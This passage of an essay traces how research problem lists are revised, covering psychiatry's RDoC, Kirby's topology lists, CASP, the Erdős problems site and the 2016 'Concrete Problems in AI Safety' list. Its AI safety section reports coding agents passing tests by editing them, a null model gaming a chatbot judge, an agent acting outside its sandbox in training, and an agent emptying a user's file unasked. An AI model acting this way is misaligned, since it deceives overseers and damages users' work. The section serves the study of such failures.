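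By 2022, grants from seventeen funding calls dedicated to RDoC had led to more than a thousand papers, according to Morris and colleagues. One of their examples is a trial of a drug for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, in patients with mood and anxiety disorders. Compared with a placebo, the drug increased activity in a brain region that responds to the prospect of reward, and this increase was associated with patients reporting more pleasure. Johnson & Johnson later tested the drug in large trials for depression, but stopped them in 2025 because it was not effective enough.

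Perlis (2025), in *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, used an AI model to classify the summaries of 8,897 NIMH grants first funded between 2003 and 2023. The share of grants that cut across diagnoses rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year. NIMH wanted this shift, but the trend includes six years before the Research Domain Criteria existed, so other influences may have contributed. Cross-diagnosis grants led to 2.4 more papers each than other grants, after adjusting for size and type, but were much less likely to lead to a patent. Grants on social processes produced fewer papers and patents. Perlis acknowledges that these measures are narrow, and none of them measures whether patients got better.

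RDoC has changed what many psychiatric researchers study, but it has not yet changed how psychiatrists diagnose or treat most patients. *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that a task force of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology believes researchers can find promising biological signals but lack shared definitions, standards of analysis and independent checks. A shortage of new ideas therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle. A field that drops a bad set of shared categories still needs a way for laboratories to compare their results.

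### Did RDoC narrow the field again?

Some psychiatrists think NIMH replaced one restriction with a worse one. In *NIMH's Straight and Neural Path*, Markowitz and Friedman (2020) wrote that the institute essentially rejected proposals for treatment studies that didn't follow RDoC. They gave the example of research on how treating depressed parents affects their children, which matters to families but has no obvious brain circuit to measure. They also cited a former director's figure that only 10% of the institute's research money went to clinical trials in 2015, and about half of that went to psychotherapy trials. Markowitz, who studies psychotherapy, had turned to the National Cancer Institute for money to treat depression in women with breast cancer.

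Markowitz and Friedman worried most about young researchers. Psychiatrists who wanted to study treatments were moving into laboratory neuroscience or leaving research. Psychotherapy trials require specialised skills, such as writing a therapy manual and training people to judge from recorded sessions how closely therapists follow it. The two feared that these skills would disappear when the older generation retired. They reported that one reviewer had already asked them to give patients on medication as much time with a therapist as patients in psychotherapy, a demand they called unprecedented and unrealistic.

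Carpenter, who had chaired the DSM's working group on psychotic disorders and later advised RDoC, defended RDoC in *The RDoC Controversy* (2016). He wrote that it neither replaced nor excluded other approaches, though he accepted that it competed with them for money. He blamed some of the hostility on early confusion among applicants and reviewers. Morris and colleagues likewise insist that the institute never stopped funding research on existing diagnoses.

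Markowitz and Friedman's own dates weaken their case against RDoC. They say the institute had been moving money towards neuroscience since 2002, seven years before RDoC began. RDoC may have strengthened an existing preference, but treatment researchers might have lost much of this money even without the project.

But the institute's own statements contributed to the confusion that Carpenter mentions. Its director, Thomas Insel, announced in 2013 that it "will be re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". He and his co-authors had written in 2010 that RDoC treated mental illnesses as brain disorders. According to *RDoC more than a decade later*, an essay by a psychiatrist, these statements shaped how clinicians and the public understood the project, and its leaders later moved away from them. An applicant who had read the director's announcement could reasonably decide not to risk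 a proposal about depression, even though the rules allowed one.

The requirement for a biological system also favoured some subjects over others. Morris and colleagues quote a critic who said, "One cannot study in rats the belief that one is worthless." They reply that RDoC does not limit research to what people share with animals, and deny that including biological measures makes behaviour less important. But they admit that the matrix could become part of "another prescriptive system", which the project was supposed to avoid, and have begun to give the matrix less emphasis.

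They also consider whether researchers adopted RDoC because they believed in it or because it helped them get grants. They are reassured that European and British funders have supported similar work. That support is some evidence that the ideas have scientific appeal, but we can't infer from it why any particular American applicant used them.

### How lock-in works

Lock-in occurs when researchers keep organizing their work around a list or set of categories after evidence has turned against it. In psychiatry, people who knew the categories were provisional contributed to it. Suppose that in 1995 a young scientist wants to study poor working memory across patients with different diagnoses. The reviewers ask which disorder the project is about. The scientist rewrites it as a study of schizophrenia, gets the grant, publishes in a schizophrenia journal, and is hired to teach the subject. Ten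 years later, the scientist is reviewing other people's applications and knows from experience that those focused on a single disorder are more likely to be funded.

The people who revise the diagnostic manual want evidence before they change it. Most of the evidence they have comes from studies that grouped patients by the existing diagnoses, because those studies got funded. Cuthbert and Insel considered this the main reason for RDoC. Nobody could build a diagnostic system on neuroscience and genetics until there were enough studies organised that way, and the old system discouraged scientists from doing them. In Zollman's model, doctors stop learning about the new drug because they all believe it is worse. Psychiatric researchers could have stopped learning about alternatives because they needed grants, even if many privately thought the alternatives were better.

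Other users of the categories made them even harder to change. Insurers decide which treatments to pay for partly by diagnosis, courts and disability programmes rely on it, and regulators approve drugs for named disorders. If a category is redrawn, some patients may lose payments and some official statistics may no longer be comparable with earlier ones. These are good reasons to revise a clinical manual slowly. They have no bearing on whether scientists should be allowed to group patients differently, but scientists had to live with the slow pace too. The American Psychiatric Association is now considering a continuously updated online manual, according to *Examining APA’s Proposed Redesign of the DSM*.

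People also come to treat the categories as real things. Morris and colleagues suggest thinking of a diagnosis as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what researchers want to know about (as a benchmark can be in AI safety). After thirty years of grants, journals and professorships in schizophrenia, scientists can easily forget that the diagnosis is a proxy for psychosis, or for trouble with memory. Those who remember may think to measure these directly.

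A field can also stay with a list because the list is right, and from outside this may look much like being locked in. Many people worked on Hilbert's problems, but few mathematicians would say that this shows they were locked in. It is more worrying when reviewers reject a proposal for not fitting the categories without considering its quality. Rejected applications would be the best evidence of this, but in psychiatry outsiders can't see them.

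The incentives that make a list effective also create most of the danger of lock-in. Researchers could ignore a Top 10 because they lost nothing by doing so. A funder with enough money to get neglected questions studied can also make it hard to work on anything else, especially if it is the field's main source of grants.

A funder can reduce this danger by funding the listed questions through separate calls and judging other proposals without reference to the list. NIMH did something like this with its seventeen calls, while continuing to accept other applications. This approach can still fail if applicants think reviewers will reject any proposal outside the list. They won't send one, and the funder may conclude from the lack of proposals that nobody is interested.

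## Revising lists and retiring old problems

Unless someone is responsible for revising it, a problem list can keep directing research long after scientists have begun to doubt it, as psychiatry's diagnostic categories did. Topologists have rewritten their best-known list twice since 1978, after gaps of about two decades or more. Scientists who predict protein shapes have revised theirs every two years since 1994.

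### Kirby's three lists

Low-dimensional topology is the study of shapes with at most four dimensions, where stretching or bending a shape doesn't count as changing it. Rob Kirby, who compiled the field's main problem list, owed part of his own career to another list. In 1963, as a graduate student, he heard John Milnor present seven open problems at a conference. Six years later, Kirby proved the last of them for shapes of five or more dimensions. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology*, his university promoted him straight to full professor and doubled his salary.

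Kirby started his own list at a conference in August 1976 and built it up through phone calls, letters and conversations. It came out in 1978 with about 80 problems in five chapters. He consulted widely but said he was "pretty much the final arbiter".

Kirby's list was nearly outdated within a few years. In 1981 Michael Freedman proved the four-dimensional version of the Poincaré conjecture, which says that any shape resembling a sphere in certain basic ways must be one. The next year William Thurston proposed a way to sort three-dimensional shapes by their geometry, and Simon Donaldson brought in methods from another branch of mathematics. Topologists now had tools and questions that Kirby's contributors in the 1970s had lacked, though they had not worked through most of his problems.

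Kirby had other work to do and did not start overhauling the list until 1993. This time he could use email, and the list grew to 415 problems, which he published as a book in 1997.

By the late 2000s that list needed replacing too, and the field had become too large for one person to cover. Two younger topologists, İnanç Baykur and Daniel Ruberman, started collecting problems around 2013, but it took them ten years to bring people together for a week in Pasadena. Baykur, Kirby and Ruberman describe that week in *K3*, their report on the workshop. They and more than thirty other mathematicians split into groups and discussed each proposed problem, often rewording it, until they agreed on whether to include it and how to state it. A second participant had to approve the final text before it went to the editors, twelve of whom were responsible for particular chapters. The group finished about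 230 problems that week. The book has close to 400, with nearly a thousand smaller questions among them, according to AIM's *The Importance of a Problem List* (2026), and the American Mathematical Society scheduled it for June 2026.

### Why unsolved problems disappeared

Most problems on the two older lists were still open when the group met, but the organisers planned to keep only a small percentage of them. Many had gone out of fashion. Maggie Miller, one of the editors, told Quanta Magazine that a problem should be interesting enough that solving it could change the field. By that standard, an old problem can lose its place without any progress towards solving it, because topologists have come to expect less from the answer. Baykur and colleagues explain in detail how a problem got onto the list, but they give no comparable rule for leaving one off.

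Whether a problem is on the list matters to the people who solve it. John Baldwin, another editor, said that if a young mathematician has solved a Kirby problem, a letter of recommendation will mention it. Arunima Ray's adviser gave her a copy of the 1997 list soon after she passed her qualifying exams in 2011, to show her what people in the field were interested in. A student who has spent years on a problem that the new editors dropped could therefore get less credit for solving it.

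In the blog post *Open Problems*, the topologist Tye Lidman agreed that solving a Kirby problem helps people get jobs and speaking invitations. But he suspected the list was either a symptom or a cause of the field's preference for solving problems over building general theories, and wondered whether a separate list for theory-building would help. He had also heard that many people may have stayed away from the Pasadena workshop because of Kirby, who has denied that discrimination explains why there are so few women in mathematics. If so, Lidman thought, their absence could have affected which subfields the list covers.

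The editors also debated whether to keep the new list up to date online. Updates would have kept it useful for longer, but Baykur valued the first two lists as historical records of how topologists thought in the 1970s and 1990s. A printed list also gives authors something fixed to cite when they solve a problem. The editors settled on a book with periodic updates on the publisher's website, and Ruberman is looking for volunteers for a separate update of the 1997 list.

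### CASP's blind tests

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids quite easily, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or longer. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, tests how well researchers can compute the shape from the order. Its categories are in effect a short problem list, since each covers a particular kind of structure for researchers to work on.

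In the spring and summer of a CASP year, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to determine. The organisers publish only the sequences, and research groups submit predicted structures before the real ones are public. Independent assessors then compare the two. In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets.

Participants can't tune their methods to the answers, because nobody has published the answers yet and the next round will use new ones. The rules in CASP (2026) also bar assessors from competing in the part they judge and participants from contacting assessors. Groups that want to speak at the closing conference must submit a description of their methods, so that rivals can learn from it. Assessors may add new measures of accuracy, but where possible they also score the results by the previous round's criteria to show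 the effect of the change.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, computed the shapes of many single proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. The organisers then dropped three categories from the 2022 round. One was contact prediction, which meant forecasting which parts of the chain would end up close together. This had been a useful step towards computing the whole shape, but had little point once a program could do that. The other two were refinement, which meant improving an approximate model, and estimating the accuracy of other groups' models of single proteins.

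Predictions of protein complexes, in which several proteins join together, became far more accurate in 2022. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reported that by 2024, predicting the overall fold of a single compact unit of protein was nearly a solved problem, and that for every target, at least one group had predicted the fold correctly. But progress in some other areas seemed to have levelled off.

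For 2026 the organisers chose categories in which deep learning, the kind of AI behind AlphaFold, had not yet succeeded. They kept single proteins but focused on the difficult ones, such as very large proteins and those in cell membranes. They also gave immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, their own category. Predictions of these complexes had failed badly in earlier rounds, though two approaches looked promising.

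The organisers kept RNA and DNA structures as a category despite claims that deep learning had solved them. In the 2024 round and a later contest, the new methods had usually done no better than older ones, and both had failed badly when no similar structure was known. Without a blind test, the organisers might have believed the claims and retired the category too early.

### The parts of a revision mechanism

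CASP's organisers can revise their list without first having to persuade anyone that it needs revising, because another round is always due. Kirby had no such arrangement, so topologists used an outdated list for more than a decade. The two cases suggest four things that a revision mechanism needs:

| Part | Kirby's lists | CASP |
|---|---|---|
| A date or event that starts a revision | None: new editions came after 19 and 29 years | A new round every two years |
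| Named people who decide | Kirby, and later three organisers with a team of editors | An organising committee, with separate assessors to judge results |
| A rule for retiring problems | None stated: old problems are simply left out of the new edition | No fixed rule, but the organisers explain their choice of categories |
| A record of changes | Dated books, with updates published separately | Results from each round, online and in a journal |

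A two-year interval would make little sense for topology, where Baykur expected perhaps a small percentage of the new problems to be solved within two or three years. The editors could instead review the list after any major new method. Freedman, Thurston and Donaldson transformed the field in 1981 and 1982, so this rule could have produced a second edition about ten years earlier. Someone would still have to decide which methods are major, so an occasional scheduled review is a sensible backstop, even if the editors change nothing.

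Readers need to know who the editors are so they can report mistakes. The editors will usually be active researchers with favourite problems. CASP deals with this conflict of interest by keeping assessors out of the competition they judge. Topologists can't easily do the same, because the people who understand a problem best are often working on it. A second reader for each entry is a modest check.

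A retirement rule should distinguish solved problems from misconceived ones, such as questions that assumed something false or were too ambiguous to answer. Contact prediction belongs to neither group, because better methods had made it unnecessary. Editors may also drop a problem because they have lost interest in it. If they don't record the reason, a student who finds a problem missing from the new edition could assume that it was solved or worthless, when it had only gone out of fashion.

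A good mechanism can't keep a list useful for ever. Chip makers revised their roadmap regularly until few companies still needed a shared one.

### When revision makes it easy to give up

The more often editors revise a list, the more chances they have to drop problems that are merely hard. Suppose mathematicians have a 3% chance each year of solving any given problem on a list. An editor who retires every problem still open after ten years will discard about 74% of them (0.97^10), although each of those is as likely to be solved in the eleventh year as it was in the first.

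One of the longest-lived examples comes from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems. In 1931, he considered sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and in a set of n numbers built by doubling like this, the largest is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The conjecture stayed open for 95 years, until an AI model disproved it, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Mathematicians had made partial progress in the meantime, so an editor who looked for partial results as well as solutions would have had reason to keep the problem on a list.

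Keeping every problem on a list can also hurt newcomers, who may spend a year on an entry that experts have privately given up on. A reasonable compromise is to move such problems to a separate dormant list, with the date and the reason, where anyone with a new idea can still find them. The 1997 Kirby list nearly serves this purpose, since it is still available online. CASP's treatment of single proteins is better still, because the organisers removed only the part that had become easy.

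### The Erdős problems site

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began gathering Erdős's scattered problems in 2023, mainly for his own use. His website, erdosproblems.com, is a living list of the kind the topologists decided against. Bloom adds problems, restates unclear ones and updates the status of any problem at any time. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult, interesting ones.

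AI first changed the Erdős Problems site by exposing errors in its records. A problem marked "open" might already have a published solution that nobody had noticed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how two mathematicians used the model in October 2025 to find published solutions to ten problems marked open. That Christmas, two young enthusiasts announced that AI had solved Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Google DeepMind then tried 700 problems marked open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the company dealt with 13 of them, eight by finding an existing solution.

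Original solutions soon followed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 1946 question about points on a plane. The independent tally *Erdős problems in the AI era* covers changes to the site's database from September 2025 to 17 October 2026, but does not separate AI solutions from others. In that time the database recorded 177 existing problems as newly resolved, some of them through old papers. The share of problems marked resolved rose from 35.5% to 47.2%, but the number unresolved hardly changed, from 640 to 645, because the database also gained 229 problems, most of them open.

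The way people check solutions changed more. At the start of that period, under 1% of the resolved problems had a solution checked in Lean, and by the end 54% did. The database's keepers also had to reverse a "resolved" status six times. Bloom now struggles with the volume of material. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), that people post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human is going to read".

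### A list that became a benchmark

AI companies realised early in 2026 that they could use the site to measure their models. In an online discussion the previous December, Bloom (2025) had declined to add AI features and said he would like to keep the site as a "purely human benchmark". He also thought the full list was a poor test of AI, because many of its problems were obscure and could be solved with small changes to familiar methods.

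Bloom later helped to build a better test of AI models. He chose the problems he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, and he and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI turned them into 68 exact conjectures. Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, Bloom picked the one that best captured the spirit of the problem. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. The best of the five models tested, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

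This selection has to stay fixed, because models tested at different times are comparable only if they are given the same problems. Mathematicians need to know which problems are open today, so the website has to change. Bloom therefore ended up with both a list that is kept up to date and a dated snapshot, much as the topologists did. The snapshot quickly went out of date, with 17 of its 68 problems solved by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark.

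Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, the company had tried about 4,000 open problems from across mathematics and published results on 372 of them. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. By 17 October, the tally of the Erdős database showed no new solutions for that month, so even a living list can fall behind when many answers arrive at once. People who write new lists have the same trouble. Two problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) were solved while the paper was still being prepared. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) comes with a promise of regular status updates and a record of excluded problems, and AI agents helped audit which problems were still open.

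Some of the people best able to solve listed problems have lost interest. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped once AI began solving them, because "there is no point anymore". In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Henry Wilton called open problems a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, and that gave them a yardstick and long-term goals. If a hiring committee can no longer assume that the person who announces a solution also found it, solving a Kirby problem may do less for a young topologist's career. But Wouter van Doorn, who does mathematics in his spare time, has found more collaborators through the Erdős site than he had before, and enjoys simplifying the proofs that AI produces.

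AI has so far helped list-keepers most with clerical work, such as finding forgotten papers and checking proofs, and less with deciding what belongs on a list. Bloom described his choice of the 68 as "a very personal and subjective judgement", and every new edition of Kirby's list has needed similar judgements. Editors may now have to make them much more often. Four months after the latest Kirby list was scheduled to be published, OpenAI's October release included a disproof of the four-dimensional Borel conjecture, a question in the list's field.

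## How AI safety's problems changed as AI systems changed

AI safety researchers study systems that companies replace every few months, so a problem can change or disappear without anyone having worked on it. Topologists, by contrast, revise their list when somebody proves something, while the shapes they study stay the same. AI safety has also had no measure as stable as the chip makers' feature size, which kept its meaning for about a decade. The field's best-known problem list dates from 2016, before chatbots built on large language models existed, so it can show which parts of a list last when the technology changes.

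### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five research problems about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had a goal in mind but the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. They thought talk of superintelligent machines often led to needless speculation, and wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today".

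Most of the examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" involve reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to do whatever earns more. In 2016 such agents mostly played video games or controlled simulated robots. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that cleans an office, and they sorted its possible accidents by cause. The designer may write down the wrong goal, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The designer may be able to judge the robot's work, but not often enough (scalable oversight). Even with the right goal, the robot may do harm while it is learning (safe exploration) or because it works in a different place from where it learned (distributional shift).

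Developers then turned to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and were at first mainly used to write and answer questions. Later they gave these models tools, so the models could edit files, run programs and work on a task for hours. An agent with tools can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot can do harm only through what a user does with its answer, as *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

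### Side effects

If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will knock over a vase of water in its way when that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else in the room that the robot might damage, such as electrical sockets and walls.

Amodei and colleagues hoped researchers could find a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version would measure how far a room is from its starting state, but a robot with that penalty would also try to stop other people from moving things. A better version compares the room with how it would be if the robot had stood still. That can also go wrong, because standing still isn't always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They suggested testing these ideas in a toy world where a robot has to move a block among randomly placed vases.

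In 2017 a team led by Jan Leike published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny worlds made of squares. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which the agent has to reach a goal without irreversibly changing its surroundings. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two later methods. One penalises an agent for making some states unreachable, and the other uses the order in which events usually happen to work out which actions are reversible.

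Chatbots have few opportunities to cause harmful side effects, but coding agents have brought the problem back in almost its original form. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, gave leading agents 150 ordinary-looking coding tasks. In one, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another, without adding them again if it is run twice. An agent achieved this by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to touch. The agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the particular harm the researchers were checking for. Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker agents had already done damage, so these results don't give the rate for everyday work, but they do show that stronger agents often make the same mistakes.

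The description of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) fits the emptied file, but the penalty the paper proposes does not suit this case. An agent that installs a program may rightly change thousands of files, so a penalty for each changed file would treat the installation as far worse than emptying one file that the user needed. Chen and colleagues instead had AI models write a separate test of harm for each task. Amodei and colleagues had wanted to avoid specifying each harm separately, but this takes much less work now that AI models can write the tests.

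Language models also seem to need less help than the old agents did. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, put two of them in a grid where the quickest route permanently traps a box in a corner. Without help, they usually took that route. When told only that a certain step had been dangerous, they usually found the safe detour within one or two rounds of practice. Somebody still has to notice the danger and send the warning, which is difficult if no single step looks wrong. *AgentHazard* (2026) is about harm that builds up over a series of actions that each seem acceptable.

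### Reward hacking

If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes to clean up. In both cases the reward is a proxy for a clean office, and the robot can increase its reward without making the office cleaner.

Reward hacking has kept its name and its meaning. Early theorists imagined a "delusion box", which an agent could use to distort its own view of the world and make its reward look high. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) called for experimental environments in which something like this arises naturally. Coding agents now work in such environments, because developers often score an agent by running tests on the project it leaves behind, and the agent may be able to edit those tests.

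Amodei and colleagues also proposed "trip wires", loopholes left open on purpose to see whether an agent uses them. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks described in *Truthgate* (2026), works similarly. No honest solution can pass its tests, so a pass reveals cheating. Leading models often pass by changing the tests or writing code for special cases. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable enough agent might recognise a trip wire, and models that recognise tests are now a practical problem.

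How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% on research engineering tasks. The models showed some awareness that users would not want this, so better instructions alone may not stop it. In another benchmark, making the environment harder to exploit reduced cheating by 87.7% in relative terms. The 2016 list of possible remedies included "careful engineering", which seems to have held up better than the more inventive ones.

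Eliminating reward hacking now looks less likely than it did. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that almost every proxy reward can be hacked, so researchers can't expect to find one that is always safe to maximise.

The agents of 2016 learned to hack rewards during training, but language models can already tend to do so when they first encounter a task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the 2017 gridworlds as text and tested four models on them. In one gridworld, an agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns a reward for stepping on arrows along the way. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off the same arrow instead.

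The prompts did not mention laps, so some of this could be misunderstanding. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model to complete laps, its score on the intended goal rose from −9 to 22, but a third model had reached 48 without that instruction. When they trained smaller models further on the visible reward, the gap between that reward and the intended goal grew.

Because of such cases, some researchers now use two terms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for something a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for what it may do once people are using it.

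### Scalable oversight

A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Its owner could judge the result well after inspecting it for a few hours, but can't do that for each of the thousands of attempts the robot needs in order to learn. Training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can satisfy that check by sweeping the dirt under a rug.

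Amodei and colleagues turned this into a technical problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only some attempts, perhaps a random 10%, but is judged on all of them. They suggested starting with simple control tasks, then moving to Atari games. One of their methods was to train a second model to predict the missing rewards.

That method did very well. In 2017 a team that included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on the list, trained agents to play Atari games using people's comparisons of short clips. Developers later adapted the technique to chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Chatbots often learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is a new form of reward hacking.

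The problem is harder now than in its 2016 version, where the owner could recognise a clean office and lacked only the time to check it. A user who asks an agent for a large program or a long proof may be unable to judge the result at all, as Bloom has found with the longest AI-written papers. Labels on 10% of the attempts are useful if the labels are right. If people misjudge the hardest cases, a reward model will learn their mistakes, and more labels from the same people won't correct them.

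Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. The 2016 list includes an early version of this idea, in which the reward function is itself an agent that looks for cases where the first agent has gone wrong. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. *SpecBench* mentions a benchmark on which AI judges detected reward hacking better than hidden tests did. But *Every Model Cheats* describes a "null model" that gives the same reply to every question and scored 86.5% on a popular chatbot benchmark by exploiting the format in which the judge received its answers.

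### Safe exploration

A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A reinforcement-learning agent has to try things whose results it can't yet predict, and the simplest methods choose some actions at random. Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration was arguably the most studied of their five problems. Researchers could let an agent practise in simulation, limit it to situations where it could recover from any mistake, or have it check risky actions with a person. Amodei and colleagues proposed a collection of toy environments with dangers that a clever agent could foresee.

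Language models have made much of that experiment too easy. The 2017 gridworlds include an island surrounded by water, which tests whether an agent can learn its way around without falling in. All four models Çağatan and Zhao tested came close to the maximum score with no training on the task. Language models have already read about hazards such as water and electricity, so they don't have to learn about them by trial and error.

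For today's agents, exploring mostly means investigating unfamiliar software and finding out what its tools do. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats this as a skill developers should train, and recommends limited permissions, monitoring, constrained environments and human oversight for high-stakes actions. Several of these safeguards are versions of the 2016 methods.

Training can still be hazardous. During the reinforcement learning described in *Let It Flow* (2025), an agent took unauthorised actions outside its intended sandbox, and the developers first learned of it from security monitoring. The cleaning robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet does damage because it doesn't know what an outlet is. Better knowledge would protect that robot, but it might make an agent that oversteps its limits better at doing so.

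### Distributional shift

A cleaning robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash an office pet with soap, because the distribution of situations there differs from the one it was trained on. Amodei and colleagues wanted such a system to perform well in the new setting and to detect when it was not doing so. As an experiment, they suggested a speech recogniser that would become appropriately less confident when given noisy audio or an unfamiliar accent.

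Some of the methods they reviewed assume that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. Suppose recordings with a certain accent make up 1% of the training data and 20% of the recogniser's input in use. Engineers can then count each of those training recordings twenty times (0.20 / 0.01). If only a few recordings have the accent, the result depends heavily on them, and if none do, there are no recordings to reweight.

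Language-model developers have relied more on another approach from the 2016 review, training on many different distributions in the hope that the model will cope with new ones. When the training data includes much of the internet, people can't easily tell what is new to the model, so they can't calculate a ratio like the one above. This makes the mathematical description of the problem harder to use, though the everyday description still applies.

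Models still fail in unfamiliar conditions. Çağatan and Zhao's four models did worst on the robustness test that moves the lava the agent has to avoid. The best averaged about −7, against a maximum of roughly 40. None of them was among the strongest models by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Outside the toy worlds, CASP's organisers found a similar weakness in deep-learning methods for RNA.

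One early suggestion was that a system should ask for help when unsure. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested this with tasks in which it was unclear which contact the user meant, and none of the trained models learned to ask.

### What lasted

| Problem | Did the wording last? | What became of the proposed experiment? | Which early methods lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Yes | Grids replaced the toy room with vases, and coding tasks have largely replaced grids | Avoiding irreversible actions, as a principle. General impact penalties don't suit coding agents well |
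| Reward hacking | Yes, though some now use a separate term for gaming after training | Coding projects provide a natural "delusion box" | Careful engineering and trip wires |
| Scalable oversight | Yes, but it now includes work that people can't judge even with plenty of time | Atari games led to training chatbots on human preferences | Learned reward models, and AI systems that check others |
| Safe exploration | Partly: "exploration" now often means investigating software | Language models nearly solve a leading grid test without training | Sandboxes, limited permissions and human approval |
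| Distributional shift | Yes in everyday terms, less so in mathematical ones | A speech recogniser is too narrow to stand for a general-purpose model | Training on varied data. Reweighting needs information that is often missing |

The list's problems stayed relevant longer than its experiments, and most of the methods that lasted were simple. Many, such as sandboxes and human approval, are ordinary precautions that engineers would probably have taken without the list. The learned reward model is the clearest example of a research idea on the list that later changed the field.

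### What the list left out

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, giving each about a line as a neighbouring topic. Their definition of an accident excludes a criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital, because the model is then doing what its user wants. It also barely covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to find. Transparency, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, has since become a large branch of AI safety.

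*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) does not clearly describe some problems that arose with later systems. Developers don't design a language model's abilities one at a time, so they may not know about an ability until they or their users discover it. A model may also mislead the people who test it, which the paper touches on in its warning about trip wires but does not treat as a separate problem. The paper also contains little about what happens when many agents work together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to look for further gaps.

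### The 2021 revision

The most direct successor to the 2016 list is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both. Hendrycks and colleagues called the newer list a revised and expanded collection "with the benefit of five years of hindsight" and grouped its problems under four main headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

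Three of the original problems reappeared under new names. Reward hacking became "proxy gaming", side effects became one of the "unintended consequences" of a flawed objective, and distributional shift became part of robustness to rare and extreme events. Robustness also came to include deliberate attacks on a model, which the 2016 paper had mostly left to other researchers.

Monitoring, which was largely new, covered honesty, "backdoors" that an attacker plants in a model, and abilities that appear unexpectedly, such as the arithmetic GPT-3 had partly learned without specific training. Under systemic safety, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using AI to defend computer systems and to help leaders make better decisions. They called the severity of AI-driven cyberattacks "speculative", but they had noticed how quickly neural networks were learning to write code. The cyberdefense proposal looks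 prescient now that AI systems find serious flaws in widely used software.

The 2021 list has no section on scalable oversight or safe exploration. Hendrycks and colleagues did suggest that AI systems could verify statements that take people too long to check, but only as one way to prevent proxy gaming. Both omissions look like mistakes now, but they may have been reasonable in 2021, when language models had few ways to act on the world and mostly produced passages short enough for people to read. Agents then made both problems urgent again, so five years in which they seemed less urgent were poor evidence that either could be dropped.

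The intended readers also affected the list. Hendrycks wrote in a 2022 companion post that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The post also covers some topics in much more depth. For example, it has a whole entry on making models avoid gaining more power than they need, while the paper mentions power-seeking only briefly, as one of several unintended goals that researchers could try to detect and reduce. So the space a topic gets in the 2021 paper is a poor guide to how important its lead author thought it was.

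### Gauthier's horses

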